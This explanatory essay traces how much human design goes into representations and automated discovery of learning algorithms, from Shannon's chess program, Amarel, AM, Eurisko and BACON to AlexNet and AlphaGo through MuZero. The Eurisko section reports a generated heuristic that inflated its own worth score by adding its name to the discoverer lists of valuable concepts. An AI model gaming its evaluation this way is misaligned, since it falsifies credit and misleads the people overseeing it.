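# Human-designed representations and the automated discovery of learning algorithms

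## Representations, learning algorithms and who designs them

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task by changing itself in response to data or reward. The learning algorithm is the procedure that makes the changes. For most of the field's history, people have written these algorithms by hand. Before learning starts, they have also decided what counts as success and chosen a representation, which is the form the problem takes inside the program (its inputs, its possible states or answers, and the moves between them). Since the 1950s, some researchers have tried to automate parts of this design work, and as of 2026 some programs propose and test new learning algorithms. How much such a program has achieved depends on how much its designers had already built in, and nobody can tell that from the finished algorithm.

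### The parts of a learner

Domingos (2012), in *A few useful things to know about machine learning*, reduced the thousands of published learning methods to combinations of three components: representation, evaluation and optimisation. One of his examples is a spam filter that receives an email as a row of numbers, one for each word in a dictionary, with a 1 if the word occurs in the email and a 0 if it does not. Each number is a feature, a quantity computed from raw data and used as input to learning.

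Domingos uses "representation" mainly for the formal language in which the learner expresses its rule, such as a weighted sum of the features or a tree of yes/no tests. The choice of language fixes the hypothesis space, the set of all rules the learner could arrive at, however much data it gets. Evaluation is the score that separates good rules from bad ones, and optimisation is the method of searching the hypothesis space for a rule that scores well.

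The same division fits a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. For representation, engineers choose how to split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), decide that each token becomes a list of numbers, and design the architecture (the layers, their connections and the operations they perform). For evaluation, they choose the task of predicting the next token, with a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. Later stages of training often add scores based on human ratings. For optimisation, engineers pick a version of gradient descent, which the computer then runs. It works out how the penalty would change if each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) rose slightly, then moves that parameter a small step in the direction that lowers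 the penalty.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, lists seventeen human contributions to current models, from the training data to the prompt, and one machine contribution, the adjustment of parameters by gradient descent. He concludes that these models depend too heavily on human problem-setting to become generally intelligent. The list is a useful inventory, but the number of items on each side is a poor measure of how much each contributes. The single machine entry covers the value of every parameter, including the numbers that represent each token, and those values contain everything the network has learned about language and the world.

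### A circle and a checkerboard

Two small problems show how much a representation can contribute. In the first, a learner receives the coordinates x and y of points in a plane and must use a straight line to separate those within distance 1 of the origin from those further out. No line works, because the outer points (2, 0) and (−2, 0) have the origin halfway between them, and any line that keeps both of them on one side keeps the origin there too.

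We can now compute one new feature, r = x² + y². The centre has r = 0, the point (0.6, 0.5) has r = 0.61, and both outer points have r = 4. The rule "inside if r is below 1" classifies every point correctly. The learner still only compares a number with a threshold. It now succeeds because someone who knew the boundary was circular chose the feature.

That person need not have known where the circle was. A circle of radius R around the point (a, b) has the boundary

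x² + y² − 2ax − 2by + a² + b² − R² = 0,

which is a weighted sum of x, y and x² + y², plus a constant. A learner that can only form weighted sums will find any circle from examples if it has those three features. So human knowledge can enter in larger or smaller doses, and the data can make up some of the difference.

One representation can need far fewer parts than another to express the same rule. Domingos gives the example of parity, which is whether a row of n bits contains an odd number of ones. Learners that add up simple functions centred on training examples need 2ⁿ of them to represent parity, over a million for 20 bits. In a representation with more layers between input and output, the number of parts grows only in proportion to n. He also warns that a learner cannot always learn a rule it can represent, because with finite data and time its search may never find that rule.

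The second problem is the mutilated checkerboard, which the philosopher Max Black posed in 1946. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut from an ordinary board of 64 squares, can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the remaining 62?

The obvious representation is the board itself, where each move places a domino and the goal is to cover the board. A computer can then try arrangements one after another. As Roitblat notes, a full board has over 12 million complete arrangements, so a person could not feasibly try them all, though a computer could do so slowly. On the mutilated board, the search must exhaust every branch before it can finish, and a larger board requires a new search.

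Colouring the squares alternately black and red, as on a real checkerboard, makes the search unnecessary. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so any set of dominoes covers equal numbers of black and red squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and dominoes cannot cover the board. The same argument applies to every larger board with an even number of squares on each side.

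The hard step for a machine is getting from the board to the count of colours. In *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, McCarthy (1964) pointed out that the puzzle is easy to state in first-order logic, a standard formal language, but the colouring proof does not readily carry over into it. He conjectured that the problem would be very hard for automatic provers, and he was right about one important family of them. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) restates the known result that any proof by resolution (a basic rule for combining logical clauses) must be exponentially long in the usual encoding, which has one true-or-false variable for each possible domino. Adding a way to reason about remainders after division by three makes short proofs possible.

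*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) gives a more practical comparison, testing a baseline solver and solvers specialised for the puzzle on five instances. The baseline handled two, and the specialised solvers handled one, three or five, depending on the format in which they had to write their proofs. The one that handled all five used VeriPB, a format built for arithmetic on inequalities. Five instances are few, and the solvers also differed in method, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

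People also have trouble finding a good representation. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* recounts Kaplan and Simon's finding that more people solved the checkerboard puzzle when the experimenters made its crucial features stand out. By doing this, the experimenters supplied part of the representation.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Examples alone never determine what a learner should conclude about cases it hasn't seen. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others before it has seen data. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and desJardins distinguished representational bias, which comes from what the learner can express, from procedural bias, which comes from how it searches. They also treated choosing a bias as itself a search.

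The no-free-lunch theorem, versions of which Wolpert and Schaffer each proved in the 1990s, shows precisely why a learner needs a bias. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of a learner that predicts on each of three mornings whether its oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier mornings went. There are eight possible histories. Any fixed prediction rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three and three errors in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule has an expected error of 1/2, the same as guessing. The general theorem for yes/no classification gives the same result: averaged equally over all possible problems, every learner has an expected error of 1/2 on cases outside its training data. No learner is therefore best across all possible problems, and one that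 beats guessing on the problems people care about must have a bias that suits those problems. That bias must come from a designer or some earlier process of selection.

The No Free Lunch theorems depend mainly on giving all problems equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that this in effect assumes learning is impossible, since past cases then provide no information about new ones. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product, a sum that measures how well two lists of numbers line up. Performance depends on how well the learner's leanings match the probabilities of the problems it will actually meet.

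Those probabilities seem to be far from equal. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Random strings have almost no structure, since the chance that a program 21 bits shorter than the string can produce it is below one in a million. Real datasets, however, compress well. The team also reshaped tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into images and fed them to networks designed for vision. The networks still generalised, although the tables had no spatial layout. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued on theoretical grounds for one universal bias towards simple, compressible problems.

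This undercuts a common reading of the theorem, that an expert must tailor a learner to each new task. Learners still need a bias, but a single well-chosen bias may work for a great many tasks. A false bias may also work, at least while data are scarce. In an experiment that Domingos describes, a simple method with a false built-in assumption beat a learner of logical rules on up to 1,000 examples, even though the correct answer was a set of logical rules.

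### Learning the learning algorithm

If so much depends on the bias, one response is to let a machine choose it, using two nested loops. In the inner loop, a system learns a task, and the outer loop changes the learning algorithm according to how well that went. Improving a learning algorithm this way, by training it over many tasks, is called meta-learning. The search space is the set of candidate algorithms the outer loop can express, and the evaluator is the program that runs and scores each candidate.

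Take a model with one parameter, w, which predicts y as w times x. There are two tasks with one example each: x = 1, y = 4 in the first and x = 2, y = 8 in the second. The correct value is w = 4 in both. The loss is the squared error of the prediction, and g is its gradient, the slope of the loss at the current w. An update rule is the part of a learning algorithm that says how the parameters change at each step, and the search space here holds three:

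- Rule A subtracts 0.1 × g from w.
- Rule B subtracts 0.4 × g from w.
- Rule C ignores the size of g and moves w by exactly 1 in the downhill direction.

The inner loop starts at w = 0 and takes three steps. On the first task, rule A moves w to 0.8, then 1.44, then 1.952, which leaves a loss of 4.19. The outer loop repeats this for each rule on each task and compares the results.

| Rule | Loss, task 1 | Loss, task 2 | Average loss | Average distance of w from 4 |
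|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.19 | 0.004 | 2.10 | 1.04 |
| B | 0.001 | 7,256 | 3,628 | 21.3 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

With only the first task, the search discovers rule B. With both tasks and the average loss as the score, it discovers rule A, because B overshoots further at every step on the second task. If the score is instead how close w comes to 4, rule C narrowly wins. With a fourth step, C lands exactly on 4 in both tasks, so it wins under either score. The machine did all the comparing, but a person picked the tasks, the score and the number of steps, and each of those choices changed the winner.

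The person also picked the candidates. A better rule is to divide g by the curvature of the loss, which is 2 in the first task and 8 in the second, so that w reaches 4 in a single step. This outer loop could not have found that rule with any amount of computation, because the search space did not contain it. A richer space, such as all short programs built from arithmetic operations, would contain the rule along with a huge number of useless ones, so the search would need far more computation or some guidance about where to look.

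Testing more candidates also makes it more likely that a bad one will look good by luck. Domingos warned that even cross-validation, which scores a learner on examples held back from its training, becomes misleading when used to make too many choices. Goldblum and colleagues found the danger small in practice, and a standard bound they discuss helps explain why. If a search space holds M fixed candidates and the evaluator measures error rates on n fresh examples, then with 99% probability no candidate's true error rate exceeds its measured one by more than √((ln M + ln 100) / 2n). For 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.7 percentage points with three candidates and 3.0 with a million. However, M has to count every candidate the search could have reached, the fresh examples have to resemble the cases that matter later, and the bound doesn't address whether the score measures the right thing.

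With an outer loop, therefore, someone who used to write an update rule now writes a search space and an evaluator, and a further loop might search over those. Domingos saw no sharp line between designing learners and learning from data, since any piece of knowledge could be built into the learner or learned from data. He thought the scarcest resource in machine learning was people's time. How much of the work do people still do when a machine is said to have discovered a learning algorithm? And what do the amount of work that remains and the speed at which it is shrinking imply about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, will arrive?

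## Early discovery programs and what their authors built in, 1950s to 1990s

It is easy to see what people contributed to the early programs, because their authors wrote nearly everything by hand and described it in print. Chess was one of the first problems, and someone had to turn the game into numbers because a computer of the 1940s could only store, combine and compare numbers. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) coded each square as an integer from −6 (a black king) to +6 (a white king), with 0 for an empty square. A position became 64 such numbers, plus a few more for details such as whose turn it was.

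Shannon represented chess as a tree, with a branch for every legal move and further branches for every reply. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives around 1,000 continuations, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. No machine can follow them all, so Shannon stopped the search at a fixed depth and scored the positions there with a formula. The formula gave each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracted half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. The final score was White's total minus Black's.

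To choose a move, the program assumes that Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. Looking three moves ahead for each side would require about a billion evaluations, which would take over 16 minutes at a microsecond each. Shannon proposed to save time by searching forceful moves, such as checks and captures, more deeply than others.

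All the chess knowledge in Shannon's chess program design came from him and the chess literature, and he called some of the weights rough estimates. He also suggested an outer loop, a higher-level program that would change the terms and weights according to the results of games, but he thought the methods known to him were impractical. Arthur Samuel of IBM built something close to this for checkers during the 1950s. His program adjusted its weights through play and used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, replacing those that proved least useful. Samuel had written the list, and he reported in 1959 that nobody had a satisfactory way for a program to generate its own features.

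### Shrinking the river crossing

Saul Amarel's *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968) used a children's puzzle to show how much a better representation can reduce the work of solving a problem. It worked through six formulations of the missionaries-and-cannibals problem, in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. If cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries present on a bank or in the boat, the cannibals eat them.

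The first formulation is the puzzle in words. The second names every person and records where each one is. Six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, can be arranged in 2⁷ = 128 ways, not counting the stages of loading and unloading. Amarel then proved that the rule about the boat is redundant, because the boat is safe whenever both banks are safe before and after a crossing. A whole crossing can therefore count as one move.

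The third formulation drops the names and describes each state with three numbers: the missionaries on the left bank (M), the cannibals on the left bank (C), and a 1 if the boat is there or a 0 if it isn't. The problem is now to get from (3, 3, 1) to (0, 0, 0) by adding and subtracting. With N people of each kind there are 2(N + 1)² states, or 32 when N = 3.

Many of those states are unsafe. If there are missionaries on both banks, safety on the left requires M ≥ C, and safety on the right requires N − M ≥ N − C, which is the same as C ≥ M. So M must equal C. The only other safe states have all the missionaries on one bank. On a grid of M against C, the safe states form a letter Z.

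Amarel's fourth formulation restated the search as a logical proof but left its size unchanged. The fifth used the fact that reversing a solution and swapping the banks gives another solution. A program can therefore search forwards from the start and use the symmetry to derive the backward search from the goal, without running a second search. The shortest solution has eleven crossings, so the program needs to search only five crossings deep before a sixth joins the two halves.

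Amarel noticed that a fixed routine is enough to move along any one stroke of the Z. In his last formulation, he made those routines the moves and kept only the points where one routine ends and the next begins. If the boat holds k people, at most 5 + k states remain, however many people are waiting to cross.

| What a state records | 3 of each, boat for 2 | 100 of each, boat for 4 |
|---|---|---|
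| The bank of every named person and the boat | 128 | about 3 × 10⁶⁰ |
| Numbers on the left bank | 32 | 20,402 |
| Numbers on the left bank, safe states only | 20 | 602 |
| Junctions between routines | at most 7 | at most 9 |

Amarel made the final search almost trivial by studying solutions to smaller cases, work that the count of states does not include. He thought a program of his day could do some of the steps, including replacing named people with numbers and proving the symmetry. He wrote that very little was known about how a machine might choose the basic elements of a description or lay the states out as a grid. People found the puzzle much easier on the grid, but he left open whether a machine looking for patterns would also benefit.

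### AM

Douglas Lenat wrote AM for his doctorate at Stanford as an attempt to have a program make up its own concepts in elementary mathematics. The program stored each concept as a frame, a data structure with about 25 slots for such things as the concept's definition, examples, generalisations and worth (Lenat 1976, *AM*). Lenat supplied 115 concepts to do with sets, lists and operations on them, but none for numbers, and left most of the slots empty.

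He also supplied about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was that if very few examples of a concept turn up, a slightly less restrictive concept may be more interesting. The program kept an agenda of possible tasks, each with a list of reasons for doing it and a priority calculated from those reasons. It repeatedly took the task with the highest priority and ran the heuristics attached to the relevant concepts. The heuristics could fill a slot, create a new concept or add tasks to the agenda.

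A run that Lenat published shows how the program arrived at prime numbers. The program had found few examples of equal sets, so a heuristic loosened the definition of equality. This produced the relation "has the same length as", from which the program built the natural numbers. By its 57th task it had defined multiplication, and by the 65th it was collecting examples of divisors. A heuristic for examining extreme cases then sorted numbers by how many divisors they had. The program found no numbers with zero divisors, only the number 1 with one divisor, 24 numbers with two, which are the primes, and 11 numbers with three.

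All the numbers with three divisors turned out to be perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. The program estimated the chance of a coincidence at less than one in a thousand and raised the interest score of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600. Lenat, who was watching, typed in the name "primes" for these numbers.

Later AM listed the ways to write a number as a product. For 12 these are 12 itself, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. It proposed 13 patterns from this one case and tested them on its other examples, where two held. One was that the list always includes a product made only of primes. In its next task, AM found no number with more than one such product. After an amendment to exclude 0 and 1, this became the conjecture that every number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. AM had no concept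 of proof, so it could only conjecture the theorem.

In *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, Lenat (1977) reported that the program AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour. According to his thesis, AM defined only about 200 new concepts, of which he judged 130 acceptable and about two dozen significant. The rest were poor, including one that tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, "true" or "false", into an unrelated set.

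The program also stalled. Its best heuristics concerned sets, and when it moved on to numbers it had to rely on very general ones, such as rules about objects of any kind. It never mastered remainders or exponentiation, and at times it got stuck composing the operation "compose" with itself. It had almost no way to write heuristics for its new concepts. Lenat considered heuristics little more than "compiled hindsight", which made them hard to write before anyone had experience of a subject.

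Lenat recognized that an author who already knows about primes may unintentionally write heuristics that lead to them, which makes it unclear who discovered them. He therefore tried to include only heuristics with many uses, and he counted only two ideas, both new to him, as the program's ultimate discoveries. One concerned numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, which the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined in 1915. Lenat stated that all the discoveries came from runs without guidance, but he developed the best ideas further by hand.

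Two of Lenat's experiments help explain AM's success. When he made AM alternate between the top task on its agenda and a random one, it slowed down only by a factor of two, so the agenda's ranking mattered less than the heuristics that had put reasonable tasks there. He also added about twenty concepts from plane geometry, and AM defined parallel lines and similar triangles, so the heuristics weren't tied to numbers. Even there, it advanced only one level beyond what he had supplied.

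### Why AM worked

In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a detailed criticism, *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*. They found that Lenat's thesis described a simple, uniform program, but that this description did not always match what the thesis showed of the code and the runs. Some crucial steps, including those leading to numbers, seemed to depend on procedures more specialised than the general heuristics he emphasised. They also argued that nobody could rebuild the program from his account, so other researchers could not tell which parts had produced the results.

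Lenat and Brown replied the same year in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They attributed much of the mismatch to the difficulty of summarising a large program in English. They argued that AM had succeeded because it was really changing short pieces of code in Lisp, the programming language Lenat had used to define its concepts. Lisp grew out of mathematical logic, so a small change to a short Lisp definition of one mathematical concept often gives another.

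Equality is a good example. Lisp handles a list as a first element followed by the rest. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first elements are equal and the rest of each list is equal too. Deleting the condition about first elements leaves a test that removes one element at a time from each list and succeeds if both run out together, which means it tests whether the lists have the same length. This one deletion takes the program from sets towards numbers.

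The same method failed on heuristics, where random changes nearly always produced something useless. Lenat had written the heuristics as long pieces of code, and Lisp has no special connection to good research strategy. By choosing Lisp, he had given AM an inductive bias towards elementary mathematics, but he did not understand how strong it was until years later.

This diagnosis partly answers the criticism, since it explains how general operations could have led to numbers. But it also implies that the 250 heuristics, which the thesis had presented as the source of AM's power, deserved only some of the credit. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, concluded that a discovery program needs a close link between the form of its representations and their meaning. He also observed that the generation of automated super-mathematicians that AM had seemed to promise never appeared. Dietterich, a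 machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, considered AM's behaviour a success but the research method a failure, because nobody had run the follow-up studies needed to explain that behaviour.

### Eurisko

Lenat built Eurisko to remove the limit that had stopped AM. He rewrote each heuristic as a frame with dozens of small slots for its conditions, actions and past performance. Changing one slot now usually gave a different heuristic that still made sense. The program could apply heuristics to other heuristics, record how well each one did, and favour those that had done best.

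Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the national championship held in San Mateo, California, in July 1981. Each player designed a fleet on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits, and each ship involved about fifty design decisions. Lenat gave Eurisko the rules and had it simulate battles between candidate fleets. It settled on a large number of small, slow ships with heavy armour and many weapons, which other players thought absurd until it beat them. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but Eurisko won again with a new design, and Lenat then stopped entering.

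The game suited the program because a computer could easily apply the rules to fight any two fleets against each other, without a person to judge the result. Lenat still did much of the work, regularly going through the output to remove heuristics he considered bad and reward those he liked. In his 1983 account of Eurisko, he credited himself with roughly 60% of the win and the program with 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. This split is his own impression, since no one ran the contest without his interventions.

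Part of this supervision was catching heuristics that did well by the score Lenat had written without contributing to his goal. He discovered that one heuristic generated by Eurisko had risen almost to the top score for worth by finding concepts that already had high worth and adding its own name to their lists of discoverers. This made it appear to have helped find many valuable concepts.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

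BACON searched for laws in tables of measurements. Pat Langley began it in the 1970s at Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked with Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In *Scientific Discovery* (1987), Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow describe its three basic heuristics:

- If a quantity is constant, propose that as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
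- If one quantity rises as another falls, compute their product.

These are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit (P). The table uses modern values, with D in units of the Earth's distance and P in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
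| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

The distance D and the period P rise together, so the program computes their ratio, D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them and gets D³/P². This quantity is constant, so the program outputs the law that the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the period. With noisier measurements, someone must also decide how much variation still counts as constant.

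Kepler published his third law in 1619 after many years of work, while BACON finds it in three steps. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter explained the difference in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992). Kepler had to find out which quantities mattered and spent much of his career on ideas that led nowhere, such as fitting the orbits around the regular solids. BACON received only the two relevant columns of data. They suggested that Kepler might have needed only a few hours if he had been given the same list and told to look for a simple equation. Simon's own research partly supports them. When he and Yulin Qin gave the bare numbers to students in 1990, a minority found the law in a single session.

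The table contains more human knowledge than the choice of columns. An astronomer on Earth sees planets move against the stars and occasionally reverse direction. The astronomer can calculate their distances from the Sun and the times they take to orbit it only after accepting, as Copernicus did, that the Earth is a moving planet too. The heuristics played no part in that step, and they could not have replaced it by multiplying and dividing the raw sightings.

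BACON's designers had largely accepted this point before the critics made it. Their 1987 book presented the program as a model of one part of science, finding laws in data, and described separate programs for some of the other parts. A later version, BACON.4, could also introduce quantities that were missing from the data. Suppose the data give the current for several combinations of battery and wire, but identify each battery and wire only by a label. The program assigns each wire a number equal to its current with the first battery. It then finds that the currents from any other battery are a fixed multiple of those numbers, and records the multiple as a property of that battery. The wire property corresponds to conductance and the battery property to voltage, so the program has recovered a form of Ohm's law. People had still chosen batteries, wires and currents as the things to record.

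Langley returned to the issue in *The Computational Support of Scientific Discovery* (2000), which reviewed successful discovery programs and listed where people had intervened. They had formulated the problem, designed the representation, prepared the data, adjusted the algorithm and interpreted the output. He regarded such intervention as normal in computer-aided science and thought designers should plan for it.

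### The first searches for learning rules

AM, Eurisko and BACON produced concepts, heuristics and laws. By the late 1980s a few researchers had started to look for learning algorithms in a similar way. Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (1987), started from genetic programming. In this method, a computer keeps a population of programs, scores them on a task, and makes new ones by altering and combining the best. A person normally writes the procedures for altering and combining. Schmidhuber proposed treating these procedures as programs too, and evolving them according to how good the programs they produced were. A further level could evolve the procedures that changed those procedures, and so on.

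Almost nothing in this scheme has a fixed form, since any program in the chosen language can be a candidate at any level. People still supply the language, the task and its score. The thesis mattered more for its design than for its results. It produced no learning algorithm that competed with the ones people were writing, and was very unlikely to, given such a large search space and the computers of 1987.

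Others made the space much smaller by fixing the form of the rule and searching only for its numbers. Chalmers, later one of BACON's critics, did this for a simple neural network in *The Evolution of Learning* (1990). His rule calculated the change in each connection from four quantities: the connection's current strength, its input, the network's output and the correct output. These quantities and their six pairwise products gave the rule ten terms. A genetic algorithm chose the ten coefficients and an overall scale, coded in 35 bits, so there were about 34 billion possible rules. In some runs it found the delta rule, which engineers had used since 1960 and which changes a connection in proportion to its input times the error. Chalmers did not supply this rule, but his ten terms included the two products needed to express it.

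Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier took a similar approach in *Learning a Synaptic Learning Rule* (1990), and extended it with Jan Gecsei in 1992. They were interested in how synapses, the connections between real neurons, might learn, so they restricted their rule to information available at the synapse, including the activity of the neurons on either side, the current strength of the connection, and a modulating signal comparable to a chemical messenger. The parameters were the coefficients of these quantities and of some of their products. All synapses shared the same coefficients, so the researchers had to search for only a handful of numbers, however large the network was.

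The researchers mainly used gradient descent for the outer loop, adjusting the rule's coefficients to lower the error that remained after a network had learned a task. They also tried genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some changes for the worse early on. The resulting rules could reproduce simple forms of animal conditioning and train small networks to compute logical functions, including some that were not used in the search. Rules found using more tasks did better on new ones. However, the tasks were tiny, and the researchers still chose the form of the rule.

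In 1994, Samy Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and Cloutier relaxed that last restriction by using genetic programming to search for the formula as well as its coefficients. Their best formula outperformed backpropagation, the standard way to train a network with several layers, on the small classification tasks they had chosen. Later projects used the same approach with far more computation.

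## From hand-made features to hand-made architectures, 2012 to 2026

In the 1990s and 2000s, most researchers in object recognition worked on features rather than learning rules. A program receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values, almost all of which change when the camera moves slightly or a cloud covers the sun. Researchers therefore wrote procedures to turn the grid into numbers that would stay roughly the same under such changes, and passed these features to a simple learner.

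*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), by Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs, describes one of the best-known procedures, designed to find pedestrians. For each pixel, the program subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right one, and does the same with the neighbours above and below. If the differences are 40 and 30, the brightness changes with a strength of √(40² + 30²) = 50, in a direction 37° from the horizontal. The program then divides the image into cells of 8 × 8 pixels and keeps nine totals for each cell, one for every 20° of direction. This pixel adds 50 to the total for 20° to 40°, though the full version splits the amount between neighbouring totals. The totals record how strongly the brightness changes in each direction but not exactly where in the cell, so a small shift of the camera barely affects them.

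To correct for lighting, the program takes groups of four neighbouring cells and divides each group's 36 totals by the overall size of those totals. If brighter light doubles every pixel value, it also doubles every difference, and the division cancels the doubling. A window of 64 × 128 pixels contains 105 overlapping groups, which makes 3,780 numbers. The learner multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to decide whether the window contains a person. Only those weights came from data. Dalal and Triggs chose the rest by hand, in effect running an outer loop in which they tried different cell sizes, numbers of directions and ways of correcting for light, and kept whatever detected pedestrians best.

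### ImageNet and AlexNet

Features of this kind dominated the early years of the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010. ImageNet contains over 14 million hand-labelled photographs, and the contest used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The 2010 winner had a top-5 error of 28.2%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

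Two years later, the best entry with hand-made features came from a team called ISI and had an error of 26.2%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, reports that ISI used Fisher vectors, which summarise how the local features of an image differ from typical ones. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with 15.3%, using a neural network, now called AlexNet, that learned its own features from the pixels. *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives AlexNet's error as 16.4%, which is the result of averaging the predictions of five networks trained only on the contest's images. Adding two networks that had also trained on the rest of ImageNet reduced the error to 15.3%.

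AlexNet had eight layers of adjustable weights and about 60 million parameters. Many of the 96 filters in its first layer came to respond to edges in particular directions, so training had produced something close to what Dalal and Triggs had written by hand. But the designers had supplied convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Each first-layer filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so the 96 filters have 34,848 weights in total. The layer applies them at 55 × 55 positions, and separate weights for each position would have raised the total to 105 million, more than the entire network had. Convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. The designers also trained the network on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, because they knew that neither change affects what an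 object is.

Better architectures then produced much of the further improvement. In 2015 a Microsoft team won the ImageNet competition with an error of 3.57%, below the roughly 5% of a trained person. Its network, ResNet, had shortcuts that added the input of each small group of layers to the group's output. Without the shortcuts, a 34-layer network had a slightly higher error than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%, with one guess per image). With them, the 34-layer network had the lower error, 25.0% against 27.9%. The team used the same data and training method throughout, so the improvement came from this one change in how the layers were connected.

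### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The researchers at DeepMind who built the AlphaGo programs removed human contributions in stages.

| Program | Human games | Input | Rules available during search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | About 30 million positions | 48 feature grids | All |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | The last eight positions and whose turn it is | All |
| AlphaZero (2017) | None | Recent positions, with move counters in chess | All |
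| MuZero (2019) | None | Recent positions, or screen images in video games | Legal moves in the current position only |

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs. Its designers described each position with 48 grids of 19 × 19 numbers. Some counted the empty points next to each group of stones, which decide whether the opponent can capture the group. Others marked moves that worked in a "ladder", a forced chase across the board that beginners learn to recognise. The network predicted 57.0% of the human moves with all these features and 55.7% with only the stones and recent moves, so it could learn most of what the other features contained without being given them. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

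The program chose its moves by tree search. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability that the network gives it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position and c is a constant. A promising move that the search has rarely tried gets a high score, and the bonus shrinks as n grows. When the search reached a new position, one network estimated who would win, and a fast, weaker program played the game out to the end. AlphaGo averaged the two results.

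AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the special features and the fast play-outs. It started with random weights and played against itself, running a search before every move. Training then adjusted one network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its predicted result closer to the actual winner. The improved network made the next searches better, which in turn gave it better examples to learn from. After three days, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

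However, removing human knowledge probably explains only a small part of that result. DeepMind had also built AlphaGo Master, which combined the new kind of network and training with the old features, play-outs and human games. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, the Lee version had 3,739 points, Master had 4,858 and a larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, had 5,185. Most of the rise came with the new architecture and training method, both of which people had designed. In a separate test, adding ResNet's shortcuts to the network raised the rating by about 600 points, and merging the move and value networks into one raised it by another 600. Search mattered even more, since AlphaGo Zero's network had only 3,055 points without it.

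AlphaZero used almost the same method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its designers stopped exploiting the symmetry of Go, where rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its meaning, because chess lacks this symmetry. They still supplied the rules and a way to code every chess move as one of 4,672 possibilities. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. This is a solid lead of about 50 Elo points, though much smaller than the gaps in Go. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

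MuZero replaced the game's rules inside the search with learned predictions. One network turns the real position into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the next hidden state and any reward. A third estimates the best moves and the likely result. Training adjusts the three networks together until the predictions fit what happened in real games. Training does not require a hidden state to look like a legal position.

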